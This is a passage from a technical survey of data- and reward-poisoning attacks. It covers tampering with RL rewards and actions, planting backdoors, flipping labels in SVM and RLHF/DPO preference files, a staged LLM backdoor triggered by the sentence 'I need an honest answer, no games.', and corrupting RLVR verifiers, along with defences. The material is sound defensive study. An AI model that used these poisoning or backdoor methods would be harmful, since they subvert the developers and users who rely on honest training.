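| Report the immediate reward as −0.7 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Yes, if the learner accepts negative rewards |

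When the agent chooses an action that departs from the target policy, the opponent carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Changing the reward removes the immediate reward for the agent's choice, and replacing the action removes the later rewards it could have led to. The opponent can do this without knowing anything about the environment, because it only has to recognise when the agent departs from the target policy.

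Rangi and colleagues prove that this combined attack can teach any target policy to any learner whose regret grows as √T, where T is now the number of episodes. Every target action must have an average reward above 0, because otherwise reporting 0 would not make the alternatives look worse. The number of replaced actions and the total change in rewards are both of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and also depend on the episode length and the smallest average reward among the target actions.

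In the example, the target action looks better by 0.1. A learner with a regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes can choose the other action at most 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 times. Each time, the opponent replaces the action and lowers the resulting reward by 0.1, so it replaces at most 1,000 actions and lowers the total reward by at most 100. With a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes, these limits rise to 10,000 actions and 1,000 in total reward.

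The owner is worse off than under an attack on rewards alone, where the agent earns the true reward whenever it tries the better action. Here the agent carries out the target action in every episode, even when it chooses the other one, so the owner loses 1.12 per episode from the start. The opponent could get the same behaviour from an agent that learned nothing by overriding it every time. Teaching the agent lets the opponent intervene less and less often, and the behaviour persists if the owner then freezes the policy.

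Even a cleverer attack can't mislead every learner with much less than √T total tampering. Rangi and colleagues point to BARBAR-RL, an algorithm designed to tolerate tampering, whose regret is at most about √T + C² when the total tampering is C. Ignoring constants, 10,000 episodes with C = 10 give a regret of at most about 200, so the agent still does nearly as well as it could. With C = 100, the limit exceeds 10,000 and no longer protects the agent. Other learners can be misled with less tampering. Liu and Lai show that the amount LCB-H needs against a common algorithm, UCB-H, grows only logarithmically when the target policy meets their condition.

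If the opponent may report rewards of any size, however, changing rewards alone is enough. In the example, a reported reward of −0.7 cancels most of the rich state's 0.9 without any change to the action. Rangi and colleagues generalize this into an attack that needs no advance knowledge of the environment. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the opponent reports a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward the agent could receive in the remaining steps. The attack's cost is again of order √T.

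Rewards like that are easy to spot, though. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, examined two earlier attacks on an agent playing the Atari game Q*bert. The game's true rewards run from 0 to 1, but the attacks produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. Many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range, which can defeat such attacks even if nobody is looking for them.

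### What the impossibility depends on

Rangi and colleagues' impossibility results assume that the opponent may change a reward or an action only when the agent departs from the target policy. As in the attacks on rewards that require little tampering, leaving the target actions alone keeps the total tampering low.

Without the condition, changing rewards alone would work in the two-step example. The opponent could report 0 for the rich state as well, which would leave the target action with 0.19 and the other action with 0. But the target action leads to the rich state in one episode out of ten, and the opponent would have to remove 0.9 of reward each time, or about 90,000 over a million episodes. The combined attack changes 10,000 actions and 1,000 of reward.

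If each combination of state and action has its own reward, an opponent could teach any policy by reporting 1 for each target action and 0 for everything else. Rangi and colleagues list attacks that alter only bounded rewards as "infeasible" in their comparison with earlier work, but it would be more accurate to say they are infeasible with little tampering.

The results also depend on the states in which the agent must behave as the opponent wants. Rangi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target policy looks strictly best in every state, including states that an agent following it would never enter. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, require this only in states that the target policy visits. They also let the opponent change any reward in the other states, since the agent will rarely collect it.

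Rangi and colleagues' proof uses an example with two rooms and two steps. In room 1, the reward is 0.25 for staying and 1 for moving to room 2. In room 2, it is 0.6 for staying and 1 for moving back. The target policy is always to stay, which earns 0.5 from room 1. The opponent can report 0 for the move to room 2, but staying in room 2 is a target action, so the opponent has to leave its reward at 0.6. The attack fails because moving and then staying still earns at least 0.6, which is more than the target policy earns.

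Now suppose every episode starts in room 1. An agent that always stays never sees room 2, so under the narrower criterion the opponent can report 0 for everything there. Moving then earns nothing, and the attack works with little intervention because the agent soon stops moving. If some episodes start in room 2, the target policy visits that room and the attack fails again.

The narrower criterion seems closer to what most opponents would want. An opponent who wants the robot to cross the walkway doesn't need to control how it would behave in an aisle it never enters. An impossibility proof that relies on such an aisle therefore offers the owner little protection. The two-step example doesn't have this weakness, because the target action leads to the rich state one time in ten.

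### Changing the record of an action

An opponent with access to the experience memory can change the record of the agent's actions without changing the actions themselves. Rathbun and colleagues use this method to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the agent sees a particular trigger, such as a pattern in the corner of an image.

They first show that older methods fail when rewards must stay in their normal range. In their example, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the good action is worth 9 even if the opponent reports its immediate reward as 0, but the opponent can report at most 1 for the target action. Some earlier attacks also forced the agent to take the target action more often during training, but this only gives the agent more evidence of how bad that action is.

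In Rathbun and colleagues' attack, the opponent waits until an episode ends and looks for steps that led to high returns. It inserts the trigger into the agent's observations at those steps and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent learns to expect that, when the trigger is present, the target action will lead to the results that its best action earned. With rewards kept in range, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in several environments and had little effect on the agent's performance at its ordinary task.

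Rathbun and colleagues reverse the logic of the combined attack. They give the target action the best action's good future, whereas Rangi and colleagues give the alternative action the target action's poor future. Rathbun and colleagues' opponent alters a fixed share of the training steps, so tampering grows in proportion to the length of training. But the opponent never needs to interfere with the motors, and nothing unusual happens in the warehouse during training.

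Sun and colleagues found another advantage in having several kinds of access. Their attacker edits each batch of experience before the agent learns from it, choosing at each update whether to alter states, actions or rewards, depending on which change would shift the policy most. In their comparison, this lowered the agent's reward more than altering only one of the three throughout. Having several kinds of access can also help an opponent hide an attack, as discussed in a later section.

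### Several learners at once

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) extends these results to groups of agents that learn together, each with its own rewards. Such agents usually try to reach an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The opponent has to make the target policies the only equilibrium, because the agents might otherwise settle on a different one.

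Changing actions alone can fail even in a game with one step. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 1. If only one does, each gets 0.5, and if both defect, each gets 0.1. The opponent wants both to defect. Every replacement gives each agent at least 0.1, so the opponent cannot make any other choice look worse than both defecting. Liu and Lai use a two-step game to show that changing rewards alone can also fail. The example with the rich and poor states is a simplified version of that game.

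They also identify cases in which one power is enough. Changing actions works if, in every state, some combination of actions is worse than the target for all the agents. This is harder to satisfy than the condition for a single agent, because an outcome that is bad for one agent may be good for another. Changing rewards works if the rewards for the target actions are high enough, compared with the spread of rewards in the game, for the opponent to outweigh any later gain without reporting a reward below 0.

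The combined attack needs neither condition. When an agent departs from its target policy, the opponent carries out that agent's target action instead and reports a reward of 0 to it. With m agents, Liu and Lai prove that

expected loss ≤ m·R(T) / R_min and expected cost ≤ 2m·R(T) / R_min

where R(T) limits each agent's regret, R_min is the smallest average reward that any agent receives under the target policies, and the cost adds replaced actions to changes in reward. Both limits grow in proportion to the number of agents, if R_min stays the same.

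They simulated the two-step game for 10 million episodes. When the opponent wanted both agents to defect everywhere, the combined attack's cost and loss grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while the cost and loss of each single-power attack grew in proportion to the number of episodes. When the opponent wanted them to defect only in the rich state, all three attacks succeeded at low cost.

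The opponent may know what it wants to achieve without knowing which policies would achieve it. In Liu and Lai's attack, it therefore explores first. It takes over every agent's actions for the first K^(2/3) of K episodes, which is about 46,000 out of 10 million. It reports a reward of 1 at every step of this phase, so the agents have no reason to prefer one action to another. It then teaches them the best policies it has found. Against V-learning, a standard algorithm for groups of agents, the attack's cost and loss are of order K^(2/3), which is more than √K but still a shrinking share of K as K grows. An owner who looked at the rewards could easily notice the exploration, because every step would show a perfect score.

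Liu and Lai tried this on three simulated robots that collect empty cans. Robots that search for cans split part of the reward, so each earns more when fewer of them search. The opponent tried either to raise the first robot's reward or to lower the rewards of the other two. It did almost as well as an opponent that knew the right target policies from the start.

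## Altering stored labels and preference data

Many learning systems train on a stored file of examples that people have labelled, rather than on rewards. An opponent who can edit the file before training starts can change what the system learns. The simplest such edit is label flipping, which reverses an example's label and leaves the rest of the example unchanged.

### Spoiling a classifier

Manheim's example of label interception comes from Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, by finding a boundary between them. Training looks for the classifier f that minimises

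γ × (total loss on the training examples) + ‖f‖²

The loss on one example is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is its label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the classifier's score for it. The loss is zero when the example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side. The second term favours simple boundaries, and γ sets the balance between the loss and this term.

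The opponent may flip a limited number of labels and wants the resulting classifier to make as many errors as possible on new examples. The best set of flips is hard to find because each flip can move the classifier's boundary and so change the effect of the others. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues tried to check them all and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

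The ALFA algorithm solves an easier problem instead. It looks for flipped labels that have a high loss under the original classifier and a low loss under the classifier trained on them. These labels are badly wrong, but the new classifier fits them well, so its boundary must have moved far. ALFA alternates between fitting a classifier and choosing labels, and takes about 3 seconds for 300 examples.

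In their first experiment, Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 of 100 training labels and measured the error rate on 800 new examples, where guessing would give 50%. They compared ALFA with random flips and with a simple rule that flips the labels of the examples furthest from the decision boundary, which are the easiest to classify.

| Pattern in the data | Boundary | No flips | Random flips | Furthest examples | ALFA |
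| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | Straight | 1.8% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight | Curved | 3.2% | 4.0% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic | Straight | 23.5% | 28.8% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic | Curved | 5.1% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

They then used ten real data sets with 200 training examples each. For classifiers with curved boundaries, ALFA reached 50% error by flipping between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, depending on the data set, while random flipping needed between 6.6% and 41.8%. Classifiers with straight boundaries were harder to degrade. Xiao and colleagues write that ALFA needed the fewest flips for both kinds of classifier, but in their results for straight boundaries, the simple rule did as well or better on five of the ten data sets.

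A support vector machine designed to tolerate random labelling mistakes still did badly against ALFA, so defences that assume wrong labels are accidental may fail against deliberate attacks. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) later studied the problem again in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, with spam and malware detection in mind.

The attack is a slightly odd example of goal co-option, though, because it makes the classifier worse without giving it a new goal. An owner with unaltered test examples would also notice an error rate near 50%. An opponent can do more by altering preference data.

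### From comparisons to a language model

Developers often adjust language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a file records which answer they chose. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits these choices. It relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

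P(o beats o′) = exp R(c, o) / [exp R(c, o) + exp R(c, o′)] = σ(R(c, o) − R(c, o′))

Here c is the prompt, o and o′ are the answers, R is the score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose people prefer a polite answer to a rude one in 90% of comparisons. The next table shows what the reward model would learn if an opponent flipped some of the records at random.

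| Share of records flipped | Records that favour politeness | Score of polite answer minus score of rude one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | +2.2 |
| 25% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.2 |

The reward model's only evidence that people like politeness is the stored preference records, so flipping half of them erases the preference and flipping all of them reverses it exactly.

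The language model then trains to maximise

R(c, o) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the language model's policy, π_ref is the policy it started with, and KL measures how far the two differ. The constant β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(o | c) is proportional to π_ref(o | c) × exp(R(c, o)/β)

If β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, training with unaltered records makes the polite answer nine times as likely as the rude one, and flipping every record reverses the ratio. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) moves the model towards the resulting policy step by step.

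### A platform that flips pairs on one topic

Users who don't want to write this training code can send their preference data to a platform or run an open-source library. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies what a malicious platform could do with the data. In its scenario, the user wants a language model to produce less hate speech, and the platform's operator wants to prevent that.

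The platform contains a classifier that recognises text about a chosen topic. Entezami and Naseh trained theirs on a hate speech data set with six categories: gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion and age. When a user uploads a preference file, the classifier picks out the pairs on the topic, and the platform swaps the chosen and rejected answers in some or all of them. If a file contains nothing on the topic, the platform processes it without tampering, so the tool would work as expected for most users.

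Entezami and Naseh trained two small networks, DistilBERT and GPT-2, as reward models and measured how often each preferred the same answer as the human annotators. The test set held 6,192 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences. A classifier had marked 1,548 of these pairs, or a quarter, as related to hate speech.

| Share of targeted pairs flipped | Share of the whole file flipped | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
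| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Someone who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. DistilBERT's accuracy fell by less than 7 points, to 59%, even when every targeted pair was flipped. An owner with no untampered model for comparison would have little reason to suspect tampering, since the untampered model also gets a third of the pairs wrong. GPT-2 lost only about 3 points, and it scored higher with half the targeted pairs flipped than with a quarter, so some of these differences are probably noise.

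Average accuracy also doesn't show which topics the errors fall in. Suppose a quarter of the test pairs concerned hate speech, as in the training file, and DistilBERT's accuracy on the rest stayed the same. Its accuracy on hate speech would then have dropped by 6.66 / 0.25 = 26.6 points, from 65.7% to about 39% if it started at the average. The model would prefer the worse answer more often than the better one on the topic the user cared about. This is only an illustration, because Entezami and Naseh do not report accuracy by topic. A user could check for such a drop by measuring accuracy on each topic separately, but this requires unaltered test labels, and a platform that holds the training file may hold the test file too.

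Entezami and Naseh also scored 1,284 texts related to hate speech. The reward models trained on flipped pairs generally gave these texts higher rewards than the clean models did.

They next used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, and scored their answers with the clean reward model. Language models trained on tampered rewards tended to give lower-scoring answers, and flipping a quarter of the targeted pairs was enough to change the scores noticeably. The largest version's scores instead moved towards zero when every targeted pair was flipped, which Entezami and Naseh interpret as a loss of quality.

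The effect on the language models therefore seems larger than expected from the accuracy figures. One likely reason is that about 90% of the 30,328 training prompts came from a collection of toxic text. Test accuracy averages the reward model's errors over many topics, while training on these prompts exposes the language model mainly to the topic where the errors are.

It is hard to say how much more hateful the answers became. Entezami and Naseh plot the distributions of scores from a clean reward model, but they don't count hateful answers or ask people to rate the answers. The reward model's choices matched people's on only about two pairs in three. All the language models were also far smaller than those in current use.

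### Why one flip has a fixed effect in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy above, which can be rearranged to give

R(c, o) = β log[π(o | c) / π_ref(o | c)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels:

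P(o beats o′) = σ(β log[π(o | c) / π_ref(o | c)] − β log[π(o′ | c) / π_ref(o′ | c)])

DPO adjusts the policy π directly to make the recorded choices more probable. An opponent who flips the choice in a record reverses what the model learns from it, but it isn't obvious how much one flip matters among thousands of records.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives an exact result for log-linear policies. Such a policy describes each answer with a fixed list of features ψ(c, o) and assigns it a probability proportional to exp(ψ(c, o)·θ), where θ is a list of weights that training adjusts.

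For one recorded pair, let v be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected answer. The expression inside σ then becomes

z = β v·(θ − θ_ref)

and the loss is −log σ(z). The gradient of the loss describes how it changes as the weights change, and training moves the weights against it. Flipping the record changes z to −z, which gives

- gradient before the flip: −β[1 − σ(z)]·v
- gradient after the flip: +βσ(z)·v
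- difference: β·v

The current weights affect both gradients through z, but that effect cancels in the difference, which is always βv. If the model strongly agrees with the record, with σ(z) = 0.95, the flip changes the gradient from −0.05βv to +0.95βv. If the model disagrees, with σ(z) = 0.30, the flip changes it from −0.70βv to +0.30βv.

Xiao and colleagues faced a difficulty with support vector machines, where the effect of each label flip depended on the others. That difficulty doesn't arise here, so the opponent can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts and add the effects together.

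### Choosing which labels to flip

Training settles where the total gradient is zero. (Yang and colleagues include a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, which ensures that there is only one such point.) The opponent chooses target weights θ† and calculates g†, the total gradient that the honest file would produce there. The flips have to cancel it:

sum of βv over the flipped pairs = −g†

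Suppose there are two features and −g† is (0.6, −0.2). Flipping each of three pairs would shift the gradient by (0.5, 0.1), (0.1, −0.3) and (0.4, 0.4) respectively. Flipping the first two is the only combination that gives exactly (0.6, −0.2), and training on the file altered this way will produce the target policy.

With many pairs, the search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The opponent may also have to accept an approximate answer. If the gradient left over at the target has length at most ε, the trained weights are within ε/m of the target, where m measures how sharply the loss curves.

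Each feature vector has length at most 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. The opponent therefore needs at least (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β) flips. For a given g†, a smaller β makes each flip weaker, as Yang and colleagues note. But most of g† also scales with β, so lowering β may not protect the owner.

The total gradient is a sum over all the pairs in the file. If the owner doubles the file with similar pairs, g† roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips, so the opponent has to alter a roughly constant share of the file. In the attacks on no-regret learners that share shrinks over time, but a learner that trains on a stored file keeps using every record in it. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues, that attackers who can only add pairs must also add them in proportion to the size of the file.

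Some targets are out of reach altogether. An opponent limited to K flips cannot succeed if

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²·[K + μK(K − 1)]

where B is the largest shift from any single flip and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up. With B = 1 and K = 10, flips in completely unrelated directions can cancel a gradient of length at most 3.2. If μ is 0.2, the limit is 5.3, and if some shifts line up perfectly, it is 10. A file of varied comparisons is therefore harder to exploit. The test works in one direction only, so a file that fails it is not necessarily open to attack.

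Yang and colleagues wrote two search methods. One uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding whole-number combinations of vectors, and suits small files. The other is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the pair whose shift lines up best with what remains to be cancelled, then subtracts that shift.

They tested both on 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data set. They chose 7 pairs at random and used the combined effect of flipping them as the target. Both methods identified exactly those 7 pairs, the lattice method in about 0.7 seconds and the greedy one in about 0.0001 seconds. The policy trained on the altered file differed from the honest policy by 0.224 on a measure of the distance between their probabilities. In the experiments on this data set, the attacked policies were only about 0.012 from the target.

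These results show that the search works when a suitable set of flips exists. They are weaker evidence that an opponent could reach a target it wanted, because Yang and colleagues built each target from a set of flips. Seven flips are also 14% of the 50 labels.

A large language model is not log-linear. Its internal features change as it learns, so the gradient shift from flipping one label also changes, and flips that cancel the gradient at the start of training may not cancel it at the end. Yang and colleagues derive the general formula and a version with constant shifts for reward models whose scores are linear in fixed features. An opponent attacking a large model would probably have to treat the calculation as an approximation.

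### A defence based on the same property

The owner can calculate the effect of each flip in advance, just as an opponent can. Yang, Xu and Lai's follow-up to their work on the attack, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), gives every pair an impact score of β‖v‖. Flipping a label changes the sign of v but not its length, so the owner can calculate the scores correctly even from a tampered file.

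Their main method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It does not try to work out which labels are false. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. For any attack with at most K flips in a file of N pairs, Trim-K keeps the average gradient within

(bias from removing pairs) + K·δ/(N − K)

of the gradient on the full honest file, where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. Under further assumptions, this also limits how far the trained policy can drift, however long training lasts.

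Suppose a file has 1,000 pairs, 100 with a score of 1 and 900 with a score of 0.2. With no defence, an opponent who flips 100 pairs can shift the average gradient by up to 100 × 1 / 1,000 = 0.1. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by at most 100 × 0.2 / 900 = 0.022.

But removing 100 honest pairs also changes the gradient. Yang and colleagues' general limit for this bias is (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.12, which brings the total to 0.142. This is worse than the limit of 0.1 without any defence. The same happens for any set of scores, because their formula for the bias already contains the whole undefended limit. Trimming helps only if the actual bias is well below its general limit, as it would be if training on the removed pairs had much the same effect as training on the others. Yang and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not rank defences.

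The experiments are more encouraging, at least for one kind of attack. They used 160,000 training pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which Yang and colleagues call a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained policy was from one trained by ordinary DPO on honest data, so lower numbers are better.

| Which labels the attack flipped | Training method | Distance from honest policy |
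| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-impact pairs | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| Highest-impact pairs | Soft trimming | 0.064 |
| Highest-impact pairs | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Pairs chosen to reach a target policy | DPO with a penalty on large changes | 0.1296 |
| Pairs chosen to reach a target policy | Soft trimming with the same penalty | 0.1232 |
| Pairs chosen to reach a target policy | Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.1176 |

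Trimming removes most of the damage when the opponent flips exactly the pairs that trimming discards. Against the greedy attack, which is closer to goal co-option, trimming reduces the distance by only 9.3%. An opponent with a specific target needs pairs that push toward that target, and many of those have moderate scores, so trimming keeps them.

The owner also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. If K is too high, the owner throws away honest data, and the pairs with the highest scores are those whose answers differ most in their features. In tests on three data sets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false, but when fewer were false, the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

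The method covers only flipped labels. An opponent who can edit the text of the answers can change the scores themselves, and one who can edit the training program can set K to zero.

### Poisoning more than one stage

A language model usually trains in several stages, each with its own data. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. DPO, or a reward model with PPO, then adjusts it to people's preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when an opponent alters the data for more than one stage.

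Researchers planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests if the prompt ended with the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." In the fine-tuning file, they added the sentence to some harmful requests and replaced the recorded refusals with harmful answers. In the preference file, they added it to some prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. An opponent using this attack therefore needs to edit text as well as labels. The researchers tested the attack on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

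The fine-tuning file had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. Altering 90 of the refusals (2%) made the backdoor work on more than 90% of harmful prompts. Later preference training on unaltered data reduced its success rate to almost zero, so a developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

| Refusals altered in fine-tuning | Preference pairs altered | Preference method | Success of the backdoor |
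| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0% | DPO | Near zero |
| 0% | 2% | DPO | 100% (smallest model) |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | Near 100% |
| 2% | 0% | PPO | Near zero |
| 0% | 5% | PPO | Little effect (smallest model) |
| 2% | 5% | PPO | Backdoor works again |

With PPO, neither alteration had much effect alone, but the two together worked. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that honest preference training switches the backdoor off without removing it, and that a small number of altered preferences can switch it on again. They call the false reassurance from testing one stage at a time the "single-attacker illusion". The name fits the PPO results better than the DPO results, because with DPO, altering 2% of the preference pairs was enough even when the earlier stage was left unaltered.

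They also report that splitting a fixed budget between fine-tuning and DPO works better than using it all on one stage. In their comparison, 0.5% of the refusals plus 1% of the preference pairs reached a high success rate faster than 1.5% of the preference pairs. However, these percentages are of different files, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples, so the two budgets may not involve the same number of edits.

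Someone who controls the host may be able to write to both files, so the combined attack is a natural fit for goal co-option. Sanderson and colleagues leave out GRPO, a newer training method that they consider robust to poisoned preferences in their setting. If a verifier scores answers against stored solutions, an opponent would alter the solutions instead.

### Stored files and outside annotators

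The mathematics is the same whether an annotator submits a false label or someone later flips an honest one, but only the second case clearly fits Manheim's definition of goal co-option. An outside annotator controls only their own answers, so submitting a false label is closer to input spoofing. Manheim's example could belong to either category because Xiao and colleagues do not specify how the attacker reaches the labels. Their closing discussion is about malicious workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

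Someone with the whole data file can do much more than an annotator, who normally sees only the items assigned to them. ALFA and the attacks on DPO, for example, choose which labels to flip by looking at every record. Entezami and Naseh object that many earlier attacks on RLHF assume access to the whole preference file, and that this assumption may be unrealistic. It is unrealistic for a crowd worker, but a fine-tuning platform has that access as soon as the user uploads the file.

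The platform can also alter more labels than a single annotator can. Of the 6,192 pairs in Entezami and Naseh's experiment, 1,548 concerned hate speech, and the platform could flip all of them. An annotator who had labelled 2% of the full set would have handled about 124 pairs, including about 31 on hate speech. Reversing all 31 would alter 2% of the targeted pairs, and the smallest share that Entezami and Naseh tested was 25%.

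Outsiders can influence the preference file without having access to it. Entezami and Naseh describe work by Chen and colleagues in which ordinary users of a language model put trigger words in their prompts, knowing that the developer collects conversations as training data.

The two kinds of false label also leave different traces. An annotator's false labels are all attached to one account, so an owner who gives the same pairs to several people may notice that one of them keeps disagreeing. Someone who edits the file afterwards can spread the flips over many accounts, after any such check has finished. A spot check against a backup made before the edits can find them, but it can't find labels that were false from the start. Asking new people to judge a sample of the pairs can find both kinds.

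## Altering the answer key or verifier in language-model training

Developers can train a language model on a task without collecting preferences if a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem and a program called a verifier scores the attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For maths, the verifier compares the final answer with an answer key. For code, it runs the model's program against tests. The verifier, the key and the tests are files on the host, so an opponent who controls the host can edit any of them.

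### Why only relative scores matter

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model gives several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, define as

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + ε)

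Here r_i is the score of answer i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The next table shows how these advantages change when an opponent alters the scores.

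| Opponent's change | Reported scores | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Invert every score | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
| Add 10 to every score | 11, 10, 10, 10 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Halve every score | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Pass every answer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Give the point to the second answer | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

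Adding a constant has no effect because the formula subtracts the mean, and halving has almost none because it divides by the spread. (A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Halving the scores then halves the advantages, though adding a constant still does nothing.)

Attack cost, the total size of the opponent's changes, is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Adding 10 to each of the four scores changes them by a total of 40 and has no effect, while moving the point to another answer changes them by a total of 2 and alters what the model learns. When all four answers fail, the model normally learns nothing from the group. But if the opponent adds just 0.001 to one of the scores, that answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, provided ε is much smaller than the new spread of about 0.0004. An owner watching the average reward would be unlikely to notice the change.

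Editing the answer key is less flexible, because the opponent can only teach a wrong answer that the model already gives sometimes. Suppose the correct answer is 42, and the model answers 42 three times and 24 once. Changing the key to 24 inverts the scores. Changing it to 97 makes every answer fail, so the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces, but that behaviour can be rare. With 8,000 questions, eight answers to each and five passes through the data, the model writes 320,000 answers. A behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand would appear about 320 times even if training had no effect on it. When only one answer in a group of G passes, its advantage is √(G − 1), or about 2.65 in a group of eight, so GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly.

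### Random errors and chosen errors

Verifiers make many mistakes even without an opponent. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Most of these were written in a form the verifier did not recognise. Tests for code tend to make the opposite mistake and pass faulty programs.

If the errors are random, their effect depends mainly on

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that pass) − (share of right answers that fail)

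which scales the average learning signal. A verifier that flips 40% of its scores at random has J = 0.2, so the model should learn slowly. At 50%, J is 0 and the scores carry no information. A verifier that inverts everything has J = −1 and teaches the model to be wrong. The formula is exact only without the division by the spread, but experiments on code generation followed the same pattern.

Deliberately chosen errors can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that wrongly passed any answer with a particular feature, such as the word "python". The table compares their results, as Gupta and Joshi report them, with results for other kinds of error. The figures come from different models and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful.

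| Error in the verifier or key | Effect on the model |
| --- | --- |
| Scores flipped on 40% of questions (Qwen2.5-7B) | 72.0% on a maths test, against 75.9% with honest scores |
| Scores flipped on 50% of questions (same model) | No learning |
| Scores flipped on 30% of questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | Collapse |
| Every answer in the key replaced by one of the model's own mistakes | 9.8 points lower on average over five maths tests |
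| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% correct, against 85.6% |
| Passes any answer that opens with "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% correct |
| Passes answers with the feature only half the time | The model does not adopt the feature |

The model can learn to write "python" but not to cause a random error. In these experiments, the damage depended on how often the feature appeared at first and how much extra reward it brought. That explains the last row, since a model that already gets 80% of its answers right would lose reward by switching to a trick that works half the time.

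Wrongly failing answers can steer a model too. When a verifier rejected answers in English, the model began to answer in Chinese.

Egashira and colleagues studied faulty verifiers rather than intruders, but an opponent who rewrote a verifier could make the same edits. Their results suggest that an opponent who corrupts scores at random may have to corrupt nearly half of them, while one who adds a single well-chosen rule can take over the training. The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and tolerance for random errors varies between models, since Llama collapsed at 30%.

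A rising test score is weak evidence that the verifier works, at least for some models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards raised its score on one maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse, and researchers disagree about why Qwen improved.

### Why the training record is not enough

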